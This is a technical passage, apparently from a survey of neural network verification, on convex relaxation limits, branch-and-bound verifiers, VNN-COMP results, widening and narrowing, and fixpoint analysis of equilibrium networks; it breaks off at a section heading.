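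The proof uses the fact that a finite ReLU network divides the plane into finitely many pieces on which it is linear. Somewhere on the diagonal x1 = x2 there is therefore a small square in which every neuron is either stable or switches exactly on the diagonal. Inside this square, the proof merges the neurons step by step, without loosening the triangle bounds, until only a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(x1 − x2) remains. The only function of this form that equals the maximum is the obvious network above, and its bound is not exact.

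This failure is surprising because the maximum is monotone, so its values at two corners of a box give its exact range. The theorem does not establish how large the error is. For the obvious network on a square of side s along the diagonal, the upper bound is too high by s/2, so the error shrinks as the square does.

The same paper also compares the relaxations on functions of one input, where the results are more favourable. The table shows which continuous piecewise linear functions a ReLU network can express with exact bounds on every box.

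| Bounds | One input, monotone | One input, convex | Maximum of two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | All | Not all | No |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope | All | All | No |
| Triangle | All | All | No |
| Whole layer at once | All | All | Yes |

The triangle also gives exact bounds for more of the networks that compute the same function. A convex function of one input has a standard form as a sum of ReLUs, each opening to the left or to the right. Triangles give exact bounds for every combination of directions, while DeepPoly with lower slope 0 is exact for only one of these networks.

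An analyser can get past the barrier by relating a neuron's output to its individual inputs, without considering several neurons together. The triangle for ReLU(x1 − x2) uses only the difference x1 − x2. But on the unit square, ReLU(x1 − x2) is also at most 1 − x2, so ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 is at most 1, which is the exact bound. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a single-neuron relaxation tighter than the triangle and two verifiers based on it. In its experiments, the faster verifier proved more than the best possible method limited to triangles.

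### A point in the convex hull that no input reaches

A stronger method relaxes all the neurons in a layer together. The tightest version takes the convex hull of the layer's entire input-output graph and passes the resulting set of outputs to the next layer. It gives exact bounds for a network with one hidden layer, because the output is a linear function of the hidden values, and a linear function has the same minimum and maximum on a set as on its convex hull. The running example has one hidden layer, so its bounds are [0, 2].

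With more layers the relaxation can fail, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show with a small example. Both inputs range over [−1, 1], and the first layer computes

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5) and u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes

f = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|,

using two ReLUs for each absolute value.

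The two expressions inside the first ReLUs add up to −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1. If u1 and u2 are both positive, their sum is also at most 1. If one of them is zero, the other can be as large as 2. The reachable pairs fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). On the triangle, f equals 2 − u1 − u2, which is at least 1. On the segments, the zero coordinate alone contributes 1 to f. The true minimum of f is therefore 1.

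The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) map to the tips of the spikes, (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both tips also contains their midpoint, (1, 1). No input produces this pair, but f would be 0 there, so the best layerwise relaxation returns at most 0. It returns exactly 0 because f is a sum of four ReLUs, which are never negative.

Later layers can't correct the mistake, because each layer's constraints have to cover every point that the relaxation passes on from the layer before, including (1, 1). Only a constraint that linked the output directly to the original inputs could exclude that point.

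From this observation, Mao and colleagues derive a general theorem. For any input polytope with more than one point and any error T, there is a ReLU network whose true minimum lies at least T above the best layerwise lower bound. One input is enough. As t goes from −1 to 1, the pair (ReLU(t + 1), ReLU(t)) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The convex hull of this path contains (1, 0.5), which the path itself misses. The function

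2T·|u1 − 1| + 2T·|u2 − 0.5|

is 0 at that point and at least T everywhere on the path.

Large weights alone could produce a large error, since multiplying the output by 1,000 multiplies the error by 1,000 without making the query harder. Mao and colleagues therefore also prove a relative version, in which the computed range is T times as wide as the true one.

Relaxations that span several layers have the same weakness, even if they consider 90% of the layers together. The proof separates the two parts of the network with layers that pass their values on unchanged, adding enough of them that no group of layers the relaxation considers together reaches from one part into the other. The networks above have 5 layers, if affine steps and ReLUs are counted separately, and adding 55 more defeats the 90% relaxation. Taking the convex hull over all layers together would give exact bounds, but computing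 it is as hard as the original problem. The theorem extends to sigmoid and tanh networks, and Mao and colleagues formalised their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

A verifier could delete these extra layers before it starts, so this proof has little bearing on deep networks in use. It still implies that any verifier that relies on one fixed convex relaxation of this kind, without splitting queries or rewriting networks, will fail to settle some queries no matter how long it runs.

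### Clipping the output or splitting the input

Mao and colleagues give two ways to restore exact bounds. One adds neurons without changing the function. Let m and M be the true minimum and maximum of f over the input set. Since every output y lies between m and M, the extra layers

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − M)

return y unchanged. For every y, including values that only the relaxation allows, the difference between the two ReLUs lies between 0 and M − m. The layerwise relaxation keeps this constraint because it considers both neurons together, so its final bounds are exactly m and M.

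This is circular as a verification method, because building the clip requires knowing m and M. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this and draw only the theoretical conclusion that, for every continuous piecewise linear function and every input polytope, some network computes the function and has exact layerwise bounds. They contrast this result with the theorem about the maximum, which rules out exact bounds from the triangle relaxation.

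However, the two results make different demands. The theorem about the maximum requires one network to have exact bounds on every box, whereas the clip works for a single input set chosen in advance. For a single input set, even intervals are enough if one nests the two ReLUs:

M − ReLU(M − m − ReLU(y − m)).

Interval arithmetic turns any range computed for y into exactly [m, M], so clipping doesn't show an advantage of multi-neuron relaxations. The maximum of two inputs does show one, because the obvious network for it has one hidden layer and the layerwise relaxation bounds that network exactly on every box.

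The other remedy is to split the input set into convex pieces whose images remain convex after every layer. The convex hull then adds no unreachable points, and the layerwise relaxation is exact on each piece. In the example with true minimum 1, splitting on the signs of the two expressions inside the first ReLUs is enough to recover that minimum:

| Positive expressions | Reachable (u1, u2) | Minimum of f |
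|---|---|---|
| Both | Triangle with u1 + u2 ≤ 1 | 1 |
| First only | Segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) | 1 |
| Second only | Segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) | 1 |
| Neither | The point (0, 0) | 2 |

All four sets are convex, and the smallest of the four minima is 1.

Mao and colleagues compare how many pieces different relaxations need. Their procedure splits on one unstable neuron at a time and closes a piece only when the bounds on it are guaranteed to be exact. For single-neuron relaxations, they count the bounds as guaranteed exact once every neuron is stable. For the layerwise relaxation, it is enough that all the images are convex, which can happen sooner. They define partition complexity as the largest number of closed pieces over all possible orders of splitting, and prove that it is never higher for the layerwise relaxation than for a single-neuron relaxation.

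The two numbers can be equal, as when no neuron is unstable, but they can also differ greatly. A network can compute the maximum of d inputs in [0, 1] by comparing them one after another, with d − 1 unstable neurons. The layerwise relaxation is exact without splitting, whereas the single-neuron procedure ends with 2^(d−1) pieces, or 524,288 for 20 inputs. The time needed differs just as sharply here, because the number of constraints in the layerwise relaxation grows only in proportion to d.

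For other networks, a lower count does not necessarily mean less time, since the convex hull of a wide layer can take extremely long to compute. The comparison also assumes that the verifier must compute the exact range, but a verifier that answers a query can stop as soon as its bounds decide the answer. For example, the triangle bound of 1.5 is enough to prove, without splitting, that the maximum of two inputs in [0, 1] is below 1.6.

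### How large the losses are in trained networks

A theorem about the worst network doesn't estimate the loss in a typical one. Salman and colleagues measured the loss in trained networks by computing the best triangle bounds. This requires solving two linear programs per neuron for every image, so they used a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time.

The table converts some of their results for MNIST into accuracies. All three networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons and differ in how they were trained. "Fast bounds" is a method that also relaxes one neuron at a time. The exact solver ran for up to an hour per query.

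| Training | Pixel change | Proved, fast bounds | Proved, best triangle bounds | Proved, exact solver | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24% | 34% | 51% | 80% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 29% | 38% | 66% | 84% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 82% | 83% | 86% | 87% |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, the exact solver proved at least 27 percentage points more robust accuracy than even the best triangle bounds can. The true loss from using triangle bounds may be larger, since the solver ran out of time on some of the other images. For the network with certified training, the solver settled every image, and the loss is only about 3 points.

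Because the networks share an architecture and the theorems apply to them equally, the difference in loss must come from the weights. For the two networks with large losses, better lines within the triangle recover only about 10 points, so a verifier has to go beyond relaxing one neuron at a time to get much closer to the truth.

Salman and colleagues also compared the largest radius at which they could prove an image robust with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. On MNIST, the attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the proved radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks with certified training. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the proved radius for all the networks. These ratios are rough because they used only ten images from each data set. Randomly initialised networks gave similar results, so loose bounds do not require the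 carefully placed minima that Mao and colleagues build into their examples.

Mirman and colleagues suggest that their theorems help to explain why certified accuracy still lags behind ordinary accuracy. When they wrote, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60%, while ordinary networks classified more than 95% of the images correctly. The theorem about three points is weak support for this explanation, because a theorem of Baader and colleagues applies to any finite set of images that some continuous function classifies robustly at a fixed radius. The function's smallest margin over all the permitted perturbations is positive, so one can choose δ below that margin, and the theorem then guarantees that some ReLU network has interval proofs for all of these images. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training doesn't produce such a network, either the network being trained was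 too small or the optimiser failed to find the right weights.

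## Recovering precision by splitting into cases

For networks trained normally or adversarially, an exact solver proved far more images robust than any method that relaxes one neuron at a time. A verifier can gain this precision by splitting a query into cases and analysing each one separately. Program analysers used this technique long before network verifiers did.

### Keeping program paths apart

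A short program can compute ReLU by setting s to 1 if z ≥ 0 and to 0 otherwise, then computing h = s·z. Suppose z lies in [−2, 2]. After the if-statement, an interval analyser joins the two branches and gets s in [0, 1] and z in [−2, 2], so its bound for h is [−2, 2]. The join loses the fact that s is 1 only when z ≥ 0.

If the analyser instead keeps the branches separate until after the multiplication, one branch has s = 1 and z in [0, 2], which gives h in [0, 2]. The other has s = 0, which gives h = 0. Joining the two results gives [0, 2], the exact range.

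Finite unions of shapes, also called disjunctive domains, can keep branches apart in this way, but they are hard to merge and compare. Trace partitioning avoids both problems by labelling each description with the path the program took to reach it, such as "through the first branch". The analyser merges and compares only descriptions with the same label, and drops a label once the distinction no longer matters. Laurent Mauborgne and Xavier Rival developed this technique for Astrée. It helps, for example, with code that looks up a segment in a table and then interpolates, since each segment has its own formula.

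With trace partitioning, the analyser's designers or users usually decide in advance where to split. In counterexample-guided refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000, the tool starts with a coarse abstraction and looks for missing distinctions only when a proof fails. The abstraction then yields a possible execution that leads to an error, and the tool checks whether the real program can follow it. If it can, the tool has found a bug. If not, the step at which the execution becomes impossible indicates which distinction the abstraction lacks.

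AI2 splits every unstable ReLU into two cases but joins them again immediately. Branch and bound, the method most current verifiers use, keeps the cases separate through to the output and splits only where a bound has failed to prove the property.

### The branch-and-bound loop

Branch and bound keeps a list of open cases. The first is the original query, and every later one adds constraints on the signs of some neurons' inputs. The verifier repeats four steps:

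1. Take a case from the list.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin, the amount by which the output condition holds. If the bound is positive, close the case.
3. Otherwise, find the input at which the bound is lowest and run the network on it. If the output violates the condition, return this input as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron with input z and add two new cases to the list, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0.

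Splitting a case on the sign of a chosen ReLU's input makes that ReLU linear in each new case, so it no longer needs a relaxation. The property holds once the list of unproven cases is empty. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

Suppose the verifier has to prove that f never exceeds 2.5 in the running example. The table shows the linear upper bound on f in each possible case.

| Case | Upper bound on f | Largest value |
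|---|---|---|
| No constraints | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the first neuron lowers the bound to 2 where z1 ≤ 0 but leaves it at 3 where z1 ≥ 0. Splitting both neurons gives four cases, and the largest of their bounds is 2, the exact maximum. Answering the query takes only the first five rows, because the verifier closes the case z1 ≤ 0 without splitting it further.

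The constraint z1 ≤ 0 also removes half of the input box, but back-substitution ignores this unless the analyser builds the constraint in. In this case, the upper bound on f + x2 is (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, which reaches 2 at (1, 1), where z1 is positive. Because z1 ≤ 0, subtracting any non-negative multiple of z1 from the bound leaves a valid upper bound. Subtracting z1/2 leaves 1, the exact maximum. Beta-CROWN gives each constraint a multiplier β of this kind and searches for good values, as alpha-CROWN does for slopes.

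When the constraints cover every unstable neuron, the network is linear within the case, and the best multipliers give its exact maximum there. Branch and bound therefore has decision completeness for ReLU networks, apart from rounding. With k unstable neurons, however, it may need 2ᵏ final cases.

Actual searches are usually much smaller. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, recorded the search trees of the verifier α,β-CROWN on five networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report sizes from 163 to 2,535 cases.

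Nearly half of the bounds computed in such a search fail to close a case. If a completed proof has L closed cases, the verifier first bounded L − 1 larger cases without success. Ren and colleagues avoid some of these failures by splitting several neurons at once and skipping the intermediate cases. If the resulting case closes, their method steps back to find the earliest split at which it would have closed.

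This only works if bounds rarely get worse after a split. An earlier example showed that they can, but on all five networks at least 96% of the splits left the bound as good or better. The method reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%, and the largest reduction was 44.7%. If every bound takes equally long to compute, skipping could save at most about half the time.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

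A verifier can also halve the range of an input. This suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which have 5 inputs and 300 neurons. Halving every input range gives only 32 boxes, and many neurons can become stable at once within each box. Halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image would give far too many boxes to analyse, and halving the range of just one pixel changes almost nothing. Verifiers therefore split neurons for images. Among zonotope-based verifiers, PyRAT splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at the same time.

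Input splitting can approach the exact answer without reaching it. In the running example, z1 is positive on the small square of side s at the corner (1, 1) of the input box, but z2 ranges from −s to s. The second neuron therefore remains unstable, and the upper bound on f is 2 + s/2. With enough cuts, we can prove that f never exceeds 2.001, but we can't prove that it never exceeds 2 with any finite number of them. Splitting on the sign of z2 instead cuts the square along its diagonal, which removes the error.

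For sigmoid and tanh, which have no linear pieces to separate, a verifier splits the neuron's input range into shorter intervals, on which the curve is closer to a line. Each split reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

### Choosing the neuron

The two new cases together cover the old one, whichever neuron the verifier splits. A poor choice can therefore slow the verifier down but can't make a proof wrong, so researchers can use heuristics and learned rules to choose the neuron. BaBSR, a common heuristic, estimates how much each split would improve the bound, using coefficients the verifier has already computed. FSB shortlists promising splits, tries them out and keeps the best. In 2019 Jingyue Lu and Pawan Kumar trained a separate neural network to imitate a slow method that tests the possible splits one by one.

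Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, use the false counterexample from step 3 to choose which neuron to split next. At that input, they measure how far each neuron's upper line lies above its ReLU and multiply this gap by the neuron's coefficient in the bound. They then split the neuron with the highest score.

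In the running example, the first upper bound is x1 + 2, which is largest when x1 = 1. The bound doesn't depend on x2, which the method sets to −1. The network outputs 2 at (1, −1), so this point is a false counterexample to the claim that f never exceeds 2.5. At this point, z1 is 0, where the upper line is 1 above the ReLU, and z2 is 2, where the line touches it. The method therefore splits the first neuron. A rule that picks the neuron with the widest range would not distinguish between the two, since both range over [−2, 2].

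Li and colleagues count only gaps above the ReLU, because α-CROWN can already adjust the lower lines. They compared their rule with BaBSR and FSB inside α,β-CROWN on three CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the average number of branches and time per query.

| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
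| Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |

On the deep network, the new rule needed about 1/200 as many branches as BaBSR but took only 28% less time, so most of the remaining time must go into work other than branching. On the wide network, it needed more branches on average, although the median fell from 5 to 4. A few very hard queries dominate these averages. FSB needed the fewest branches on all three networks and was the fastest on two of them.

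The false counterexample accounts for little of the gain on the deep network. When Li and colleagues measured the gaps at the centre of the input region instead, the average rose only from 8 branches to 11. When they also counted the gaps below the ReLU, it rose to nearly 1,000. The counterexample mattered more on the wide network, where using the centre raised the average by about half.

### Constraints on several neurons

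Splitting gives an exact bound for the running example, but so does one extra constraint. The difference h1 − z1/2 equals |z1|/2, which is at most 1, and the same holds for the second neuron. Adding these separate limits gives

h1 + h2 ≤ z1/2 + z2/2 + 2 = x1 + 2,

the bound of 3 from before. Considered together, however, the two differences add up to the larger of |x1| and |x2|, which is at most 1. This gives f ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2 without any branching.

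An analyser can find such a constraint by splitting the two neurons locally. In the four sign cases, the sum of the differences is x1, x2, −x2 or −x1, each of which is at most 1. The analyser keeps the largest of the four limits as one inequality and discards the cases. Trace partitioning likewise separates cases for a short calculation and then merges them.

Optimisation researchers call an inequality of this kind a cutting plane because it cuts off points that the relaxation allows but no input produces. Mao and colleagues' theorem on partition complexity, which compares how many cases different relaxations need, applies to the extreme version in which the constraints cover a whole layer. In practice, the difficulty is choosing a few useful constraints from a very large number.

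In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) add joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time. They choose the neurons with a score adapted from a branching heuristic, reasoning that a neuron worth splitting is probably also worth bounding more tightly. They stop at three because the number of sign patterns to consider grows from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four.

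They tested the idea in the verifier Marabou on 344 robustness queries for small MNIST networks, with a limit of almost four hours per query. Marabou solved 202 queries with its usual initial bounds from DeepPoly and 301 with joint constraints on the selected neurons. With constraints on nearly all neurons it solved only 94, because computing the constraints took so long. On one network with softmax and multiplications, however, it solved all 36 queries with constraints on nearly all neurons and 29 with constraints on only the selected ones.

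Verifiers can also derive constraints from cases they have already proved. Suppose a verifier has proved the property for the case in which neurons 3 and 5 are active and neuron 7 is inactive. If the bound still proves the property without the condition on neuron 5, then no counterexample can combine an active neuron 3 with an inactive neuron 7. If s is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, this means s3 ≤ s7, and the verifier can add that inequality to every remaining case.

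α,β-CROWN infers cutting planes from its search in this way. NeuralSAT, a verifier modelled on solvers for logical formulas, similarly learns clauses from failed combinations. Both methods let the verifier close a combination once instead of rediscovering it in many branches.

### Merging neurons and separating them again

Another form of counterexample-guided refinement simplifies the network itself. In 2020 Yizhak Elboher, Justin Gottschlich and Guy Katz proposed merging neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. An upper bound proved for the smaller network also holds for the original.

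For example, let both inputs lie in [0, 1] and let

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + 0.9·x2) + ReLU(0.8·x1 + x2).

Taking the larger of the two weights for each input gives one merged neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2). Its output is doubled because it replaces two neurons. Since the inputs are not negative, 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) is at least g everywhere. This upper bound never exceeds 4, so g never does either.

This network is too coarse to prove that g never exceeds 3.8. It returns 4 at (1, 1), but g is only 3.7 there, so the counterexample is false. The verifier separates the two merged neurons and tries the proof again. In a large network, it would separate only some of the merged neurons, again using the false counterexample to help choose them.

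The method depends on finding neurons with similar weights. Merging neurons whose weights have opposite signs can make the bound very loose, and the verifier may then have to restore most of the network. Neurons that raise the output must also stay separate from neurons that lower it, and a neuron that does both has to be duplicated first. Merging is not among the techniques listed for any of the 13 tools in the 2026 verification competition.

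### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP tests verifiers on benchmarks, which are sets of related queries. In 2026 its regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries on 467 networks. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Entrants could choose between equally priced machines with or without a graphics processor. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools again combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

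α,β-CROWN won by deciding 3,164 queries, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT and NeuralSAT each decided slightly under 80%. The winner's share depends partly on safeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers that supplies 1,080 of the queries. Without it, α,β-CROWN decided 91%.

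SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competition entry that never splits, gives a rough idea of what splitting adds. It searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and alpha-CROWN. On a set of malware classifiers it proved 120 properties, one fewer than the winner. On ACAS Xu it proved 54, while the winner proved 139. Over the whole track it found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and has no results for a third of the benchmarks.

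*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN decided 2,575 queries, 95% of that year's regular track. That track had only 16 benchmarks, so the overall shares aren't comparable between years. The table shows a rough trend using the winner's results on benchmarks that appeared in both years.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Decided 2025 | Decided 2026 |
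|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 64.5% | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 62.5% | 61.5% |

The clearest improvement is on CIFAR-100. The numbers of proofs and counterexamples show that the queries changed between the years, so differences of a point or two mean little. These percentages also don't estimate certified accuracy. For CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers, for example, the benchmark's designers removed queries that CROWN could prove without splitting.

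A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN decided all 18 VGG-16 queries, some of which change only a single pixel. The transformers are probably difficult partly because they use softmax, which splitting does not make linear.

Of the 209 queries that α,β-CROWN left undecided in 2026, 77 concern these transformers and 63 the residual networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Another 28 come from fully connected image classifiers with a time limit of about 30 seconds, and 22 from networks with certified training. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, while the next best result was 123. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound tools, since its designers removed most queries with counterexamples.

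The certified-training benchmark is new and deliberately hard. Konstantin Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 queries for six networks produced by certified training, and 5% remained undecided. He then selected 60 queries for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. The winner had an average of six minutes per query and decided 38 of the 60.

Undecided queries can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. In Kaulen's first run, a network for CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, with 6.6% of the images undecided. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, with 14.3% undecided. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the second, so either could be more robust.

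Some queries that are hard in theory were easy for the best tools. One benchmark encodes 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks, much as the hardness proof does. The formulas have up to 100 variables, so a formula can have about 10³⁰ true/false assignments. Four tools still decided all 100 queries, with about 100 seconds allowed for each. Another benchmark, ReLUSplitter, rewrites networks to add unstable neurons without changing the function they compute. α,β-CROWN decided 78% of its queries in 2025 and all of them in 2026, though the 2026 set was smaller.

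## Loops, widening and networks that iterate

The networks in the preceding sections compute their output in a fixed number of steps. Other networks repeat a step until a value settles, an input sequence ends or someone switches the machine off. Programs often contain similar loops, which can run any number of times, and program analysis has standard tools for them, but only some of these tools suit neural networks that iterate.

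### Ascending iteration

To analyse a loop, an analyser looks for a set that contains every initial state and that one pass through the loop maps into itself. Such a set is an invariant, and it contains every state the loop can ever reach. Ascending iteration builds one from below. Let a₀ describe the initial states, let T be a sound transformer for one pass, and let ⊔ be the join. The analyser repeatedly computes

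aₙ₊₁ = a₀ ⊔ T(aₙ)

and stops when the new description adds nothing to the old one.

The analysis of a loop may never stop. If a program sets i to 0 and then adds 1 forever, the intervals for i are [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on. A 32-bit counter would reach its largest value, but only after about two billion passes. Some domains avoid the problem because no sequence of descriptions in them can keep growing forever. Monniaux's example is systems of linear equations over n variables. Each time the set of solutions grows, its dimension rises by at least one, which can happen at most n times.

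### Widening and narrowing

For intervals and most other numerical domains, the analyser has to extrapolate. A widening is an operator ∇ on descriptions that satisfies three conditions:

- x ⊑ x ∇ y.
- y ⊑ x ∇ y.
- For any descriptions y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on, the sequence xₙ₊₁ = xₙ ∇ yₙ stops changing after finitely many steps.

The analyser replaces the ascending iteration with aₙ₊₁ = aₙ ∇ (a₀ ⊔ T(aₙ)). The usual widening for intervals sets a bound to infinity if it has moved and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so each bound can change only once. For the endless counter, [0, 0] ∇ [0, 1] is [0, ∞), which is already an invariant.

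Monniaux (2018), in *A minimalistic look at widening operators*, points out that the soundness proof relies on x ∇ y covering y and on the sequence stopping, but doesn't require T to be monotone or the domain to be a lattice. Widening is therefore sound even with the non-monotone rules that analysers use for zonotopes and linear bounds.

Widening often gives a looser bound than necessary, and narrowing can tighten it. If a covers every reachable state, then so does b = a₀ ⊔ T(a), because every reachable state is either initial or the result of one pass from another reachable state. When b is smaller than a, the analyser can tighten a towards b. A narrowing is an operator Δ such that b ⊑ a Δ b ⊑ a whenever b ⊑ a, and repeated narrowing must stop after finitely many steps. The simplest version analyses the loop body a fixed number of extra times.

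Widening followed by another pass works well when the loop has a limit. Suppose a program starts i at 0 and adds 1 while i is below 100. Widening gives [0, ∞) for i. In the next pass, the loop condition cuts this to [0, 99], adding 1 gives [1, 100], and joining this with the initial 0 gives [0, 100], which is exact.

### A circular index

Monniaux describes a short program for which narrowing stops before reaching the smallest invariant. The variable i starts at 0. In each round of an endless loop, the program either leaves i alone or adds 1 to it, and it resets i to 0 if the result exceeds 42. At the end of the round, it asserts that i is below 1,000 and would halt if that were false. The smallest invariant is [0, 42].

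The analysis starts with [0, 0], gets [0, 1] after one round and widens to [0, ∞). Narrowing then runs the loop body again. The rounds that change i produce values in [0, 42], but the rounds that leave it unchanged keep all of [0, ∞). Only the assertion reduces the range, to [0, 999], since i is at most 999 in any run that continues past it. Further passes don't improve this result.

An equation shows why. For [0, h] to remain unchanged by a round, h has to satisfy

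h = min(max(min(42, h + 1), h), 999).

Every whole number from 42 to 999 is a solution. Passes that start from infinity stop at the largest solution, 999, while the smallest invariant corresponds to the smallest, 42. An automatic solver can find the smallest solution by trying the possible cases of min and max, but only for programs whose equations it can handle.

Monniaux concludes that the assertion cannot be proved from [0, 999]. This seems too pessimistic, because another pass starting from [0, 999] never reaches 1,000 and so proves the assertion. However, no number of further passes can prove that i stays at or below 42, which is the bound that matters when i is an array index.

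The analyser finds the exact answer if it is given the less precise input that i begins somewhere in [0, 42]. One round maps this interval into itself, so the analysis stops before any widening. More precise information leads to a less precise result here, as it did with the linear bounds that got worse on a smaller box. Astrée reduces such losses by widening to preset thresholds before it drops a bound.

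A feed-forward network has no loops, so its analysis doesn't need widening. Widening also couldn't recover the precision lost with depth, because it only enlarges the set of values the analysis considers possible.

### Equilibrium networks

An equilibrium network replaces a stack of different layers with a single layer that it applies repeatedly until the result stops changing. The final result is a fixed point, a value s for which s = g(x, s), where x is the input and g is one application of the layer. In general, such a network may have no fixed point or several. In 2020, Ezra Winston and Zico Kolter introduced monDEQ, a restricted form whose weights guarantee exactly one fixed point.

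Ordinary loop analysis gives loose bounds here because an invariant has to contain the starting value as well as the final ones. Take the step s ← (s + x)/2, where x lies in [1, 2] and s starts at 0. The value of s converges to x, so the possible final values are [1, 2]. But the best interval invariant is [0, 2], which is too loose to prove that the final value is at least 0.9.

*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) presents an analyser called Craft that drops the join. Craft applies the abstract step repeatedly, keeping only the latest description, until a new description lies inside the previous one. In the example, if the current interval is [0.5, 2.5], the next is [0.75, 2.25], which lies inside it.

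This containment is enough to prove that the interval includes every final value. Any run that starts inside [0.5, 2.5] can never leave, because the abstract step is sound. The step converges to the same fixed point from every starting value, so that fixed point must also lie inside. The argument depends on two properties of the network:

- **Convergence.** Without it, a run could stay inside the interval forever and never settle.
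- **Uniqueness.** Without it, a run that starts inside the interval could settle on a different fixed point from the one the network finds.

Once Craft has shown containment, it takes further steps to tighten the result, much as narrowing does. Applying the step leaves a fixed point unchanged, so a sound rule keeps it inside the result. In the example, the next intervals are [0.875, 2.125] and [0.9375, 2.0625], and the second is enough to prove that the final value is at least 0.9. Later descriptions don't have to lie inside one another.

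Iteration alone may not produce a set that lies inside the previous one. Craft starts from the fixed point for a single input, here 1.5 for x = 1.5, and the intervals then grow from [1.25, 1.75] to [1.125, 1.875] and so on towards [1, 2]. Craft therefore enlarges its sets during this phase, enough for the next step to shrink them. Widening also enlarges sets, but it does so to make a growing sequence stop.

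### Testing containment quickly

Craft must check containment after every step, and an exact check for zonotopes would take too long. A known approximate check solves a linear program and takes time of order p⁶ for p neurons. Müller and colleagues designed a variant of the zonotope, the CH-Zonotope, whose check takes time of order p³. For 100 neurons, p⁶ is a trillion and p³ is a million.

A CH-Zonotope is the sum of a zonotope and a box. Before each check, Craft compresses the zonotope part of the outer shape to p linearly independent noise vectors. Every noise vector of the inner shape is then a unique linear combination of the outer ones. If both shapes have the same centre and no box part, the inner shape fits inside the outer one whenever the absolute coefficients for each outer vector add up to at most 1.

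The diamond in the running example has the noise vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). To test whether it contains the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], write the box's vectors as

(1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1)
(0, 1) = ½(1, 1) − ½(1, −1).

The absolute coefficients add up to 1 for each of the diamond's vectors, so the box fits inside the diamond, with its corners on the edges. The check can miss a real containment, but it never reports a false one. Compressing the noise vectors also keeps the description from growing, since every unstable ReLU in every step would otherwise add a term.

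### What Craft proved

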